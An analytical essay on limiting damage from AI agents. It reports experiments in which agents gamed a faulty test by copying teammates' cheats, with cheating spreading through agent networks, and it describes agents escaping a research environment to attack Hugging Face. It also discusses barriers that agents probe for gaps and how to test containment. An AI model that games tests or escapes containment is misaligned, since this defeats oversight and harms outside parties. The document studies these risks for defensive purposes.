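Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told the agent not to bypass the tests or write special code for particular inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of code their teammates had submitted.

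| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Rejecting bad work limits the damage it does but doesn't stop other agents from copying it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

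To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one agent was planted to always cheat, 64 were planted to submit honest code, and the other 191 could do either. Every agent saw its six neighbors' latest code. In networks where the honest agents kept quiet, 11% of the 191 cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% did, or about 57 agents per network. The rate among agents with no cheating neighbor was 2%, which would be about four of the 191.

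Cheating was unusually tempting in these experiments because no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The percentages therefore do not predict how often agents cheat in real work. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. The same model, under the same rule against cheating, behaved very differently depending on what its teammates had done, so a developer that tests an agent alone could badly underestimate how many agents will misbehave at once.

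Some of the results are reassuring. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of the agents in the networks cheated after three rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Cheating also carried over less when a new agent took over. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may be a simple way to keep cheating from spreading.

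### Barriers that the system can affect

The same barrier can be more likely to fail against an AI agent than against a fire, because the agent can search for gaps. Suppose one of the 1,000 routes through a barrier is open. A fire that follows one route at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. An agent that tries 50 different routes an hour is certain to get through within 20 hours, and 50 such agents that divide the routes between them need at most 24 minutes.

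A barrier that stops a weak model may also have many gaps that only a more skilled model could find and use. When the weak model fails to get past it, the developer learns only that the barrier is strong enough for that model.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment that should have contained them, reached the public internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

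OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state still has to prove its allegations. OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an attack. In the British sweet factory case, the court required the danger to be foreseeable but not the exact sequence of events. If an American court reasoned the same way, a developer could not defend itself by saying that its agents had found an unexpected way out.

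California also objects to making other people pay for protection against AI companies' experiments. This is a problem for anyone who wants society to become more resilient so that developers can take more risks. For example, Hugging Face could have spent more on security, but it had not agreed to take part in the test.

### Safer systems get more to do

People often respond to a safety measure by accepting more exposure to the hazard. Geographers call one example the levee effect. When a levee stops the usual floods, more people build houses behind it and fewer protect their own homes, so a flood that overtops the levee does more damage than it would have before the levee was built.

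In *The safe development paradox*, Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) used a computer model of flooding in the European Union to estimate the size of this paradox. They compared governments that raise flood defenses in advance with those that act only after a flood. Acting in advance reduced the expected damage to homes in 2050 from about €10bn a year to €4.5bn. But it increased the average damage from an extreme flood by 4.4% to 8.6%, depending on the flood's severity, and by 30% or more in a few percent of regions. Extreme floods did more damage mainly because households did less to protect themselves.

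The defenses were still worth building in this model, because they prevented far more damage from frequent floods than they added from rare ones. Policy could also offset most of the levee effect: when governments required builders to raise new houses above flood level, the median increase in damage from the rarest floods fell from about 6% to 1.6%. The size of these effects is uncertain because the model applies Dutch data on population growth to the whole EU.

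The evidence on whether individuals take more risks when they feel better protected, known as risk compensation, is more disputed. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had saved almost no lives overall, because drivers responded by driving more dangerously and more pedestrians died. But in a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives and found no significant evidence of more careless driving. These studies don't justify assuming that greater risk-taking always cancels out a safety measure, or that it never does.

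There is clear evidence that exposure to AI agents is growing, but the evidence that people are becoming more careless with them is mixed. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. They may be watching more selectively rather than paying less attention.

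Users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate does not prove that users have stopped reading them. Anthropic has made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans and says this mode performed at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but it is plausible if many users were approving requests out of habit.

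An improvement in safety can still leave the total risk higher if people respond by using the AI more and loosening its limits. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and its owner then gives it 20 times as many tasks and raises the limit on its payment card from $100 to $5,000. If each error uses up the full limit, the expected loss is now 100 times as large, even though the card still limits the damage as designed.

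### What past losses say about the worst one

Companies often estimate their largest possible loss from past losses. This works badly when losses are heavy-tailed, because the total then depends mostly on a few extreme events. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that experience alone can never show how likely an extreme disaster is, because such disasters are too rare and too unlike anything observed before.

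*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming by the end of the century. As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls at least exponentially in a thin-tailed distribution and more slowly in a fat-tailed one.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
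| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The two distributions give the same probability at 4.5°C, but at 20°C the fat-tailed one gives a probability almost 400 times as high. Suppose the same numbers described a company's losses from AI in millions of dollars. A record of 20 losses, all below $10m, would be only about twice as likely with the thin tail as with the fat one, so the company could hardly tell from that record which kind of risk it had.

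Weitzman draws a more drastic conclusion, which he calls the dismal theorem. In a common economic model, an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people's consumption approaches zero. If the distribution of possible outcomes has a fat enough tail toward such a collapse, the expected value of preventing warming is infinite, and under a cost-benefit analysis society should give up almost everything it produces to prevent a little warming. Weitzman does not recommend this, and avoids the infinity by treating the end of civilization as a finite loss. The answer then depends heavily on the size of that loss, which nobody knows.

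Pindyck objects that even the last scrap of food has a finite value. In his model, without a ceiling on value, an extra unit of consumption is worth on average 13 times as much as it would be without warming if the tail is thin, and infinitely more if the tail is fat. If the value stops rising once warming passes 10°C, his formulas give multiples of 12.6 for the thin tail and 12.8 for the fat one, so the choice of tail hardly matters. If the value stops rising only at 20°C, they give 13.0 and 20.8.

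If a dependable damage limit caps an agent's losses at $100, the company using it does not need to know how likely a $1m loss would have been without the limit. But if the limit is only an estimate, a mistake in it costs far more when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are relatively likely.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agrees that extreme events can matter greatly but considers Weitzman's assumptions very strong. Under those assumptions, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit Earth. Nordhaus argues that data on past climates provide a secure, though high, upper bound on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases. He also finds that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a tail fat enough for the dismal theorem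 to apply.

There is no comparable history for advanced AI, but a method that Nordhaus describes for earthquakes could help. A planner decides how far from a fault line to allow buildings, first considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then adding rarer and rarer ones. The planner can leave out the extreme events if the safe distance soon stops changing, but they dominate the decision if it keeps growing. A developer could likewise assume a worst loss of $1m, then $10m, then $100m, and see whether its choice of safeguards changes. For an agent with a $100 prepaid card and no other access, the choice would stay the same. For an agent that administers a hospital's computers, it might keep changing even when the assumed loss is well above any the hospital has ever had.

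### Response time and irreversible release

Many damage limits depend on someone stopping a failure in time. The harm is then roughly the agent's speed multiplied by how long the operator takes to stop it. If an agent corrupts 10 records a minute and its operator stops it after 10 minutes, it will have damaged 100 records. A version that works 100 times as fast would damage 10,000 in the same time. To keep the damage to 100 records, the operator would have to stop it within six seconds, which in practice requires an automatic stop.

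Detecting a failure often takes longer than stopping it. According to California's complaint, the Hugging Face attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

A developer can't stop people from using a model once it has published the weights. Suppose a flaw causes $5m of harm a month and is discovered a month after release. If the developer runs the model only on its own computers, it can withdraw the model then, limiting the harm to $5m. If it has published the weights and people use the copies for five years, the total is $300m. The monthly harm could also grow as people connect the model to better tools.

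This difference affects how much testing is worthwhile. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, and three more months of testing would have an 80% chance of finding it, testing saves an expected $200,000 for the model that the developer can withdraw and $12m for the one it cannot. A delay that costs $3m in lost benefits is therefore worthwhile only if the developer plans to publish the weights.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Pindyck makes this point about climate policy. Greenhouse gases emitted during a delay stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, though society also cannot recover the money it spends on reducing them. If a developer delays a medical model, releasing it later cannot help patients who died in the meantime. Developers therefore cannot assume that delay is always the cautious choice, even though they can usually still publish a model after waiting and can never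 undo its publication.

### Limits that can survive better AI

More capable AI also helps people limit the damage. If an agent and its monitor both become 100 times as fast, the agent does the same amount of harm before the monitor stops it. Better models can write repairs sooner, and Vaid's results suggest that some of them will report a problem that others exploit. Waymo's cars will need less human help in the next blackout if they can recognize it themselves.

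However, these gains are uneven. Software can detect an intruder in seconds, but the factory still limits how quickly a damaged power transformer can be rebuilt.

Some limits work without anyone having to keep up with the AI. The prepaid card limits the shopping assistant's spending however intelligent the assistant is. A robot arm bolted to the floor cannot reach the next room. An agent cannot leak a file that isn't on any computer it can reach. As in the cases of lost backups, the copy that survives is the one the agent doesn't have the credentials to delete.

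Such limits block only specific routes to damage. A capable agent with a $100 card might find another account to use or persuade its owner to add money, and people can move objects for a robot that can't reach them. Permissions are also only as secure as the software that enforces them, and the December 2026 cyber result gives good reason to doubt that this software is secure. Withholding an ability altogether is safer than granting it and relying on software to restrict its use, but it makes the agent less useful. Owners will therefore be under pressure to relax the limit as the agent improves.

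### Evidence that a limit still holds

A developer can check a limit only by testing it against the system it will have to contain. The test must use the newest model, give it all the tools and time it will have once deployed, and reward it for getting past the limit. Results from the previous model are a poor substitute, because a newer model may succeed where the older one always failed, as happened in the December test.

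The number of test attempts matters too. If a model fails to breach a barrier in 300 independent attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 1%. That may be low enough for one agent that rarely encounters the barrier, but if 1,000 agents each made one attempt a day, a 1% success rate would mean an average of 10 breaches a day.

The developer has to test the whole fleet together for shared failures. In a news report on LexisNexis about the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the robotaxis could handle an earthquake. A company could simulate one by having every car request help at once while some roads and phone networks are out of service. If waiting times stay short at several times the expected number of requests,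 the company has some evidence of a safety margin.

Operators can measure response time with unannounced drills, counting from the first harmful action rather than the first alarm. They should also add up what all their agents could spend, delete or disclose together. If 1,000 agents each have a $100 card, together they can spend $100,000, and that total rises whenever someone raises a card's balance or adds an agent.

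A long period without losses is much weaker evidence. In the example of 1,000 agents that all share one fault, the company has a 69% chance of having no failures in its first year.
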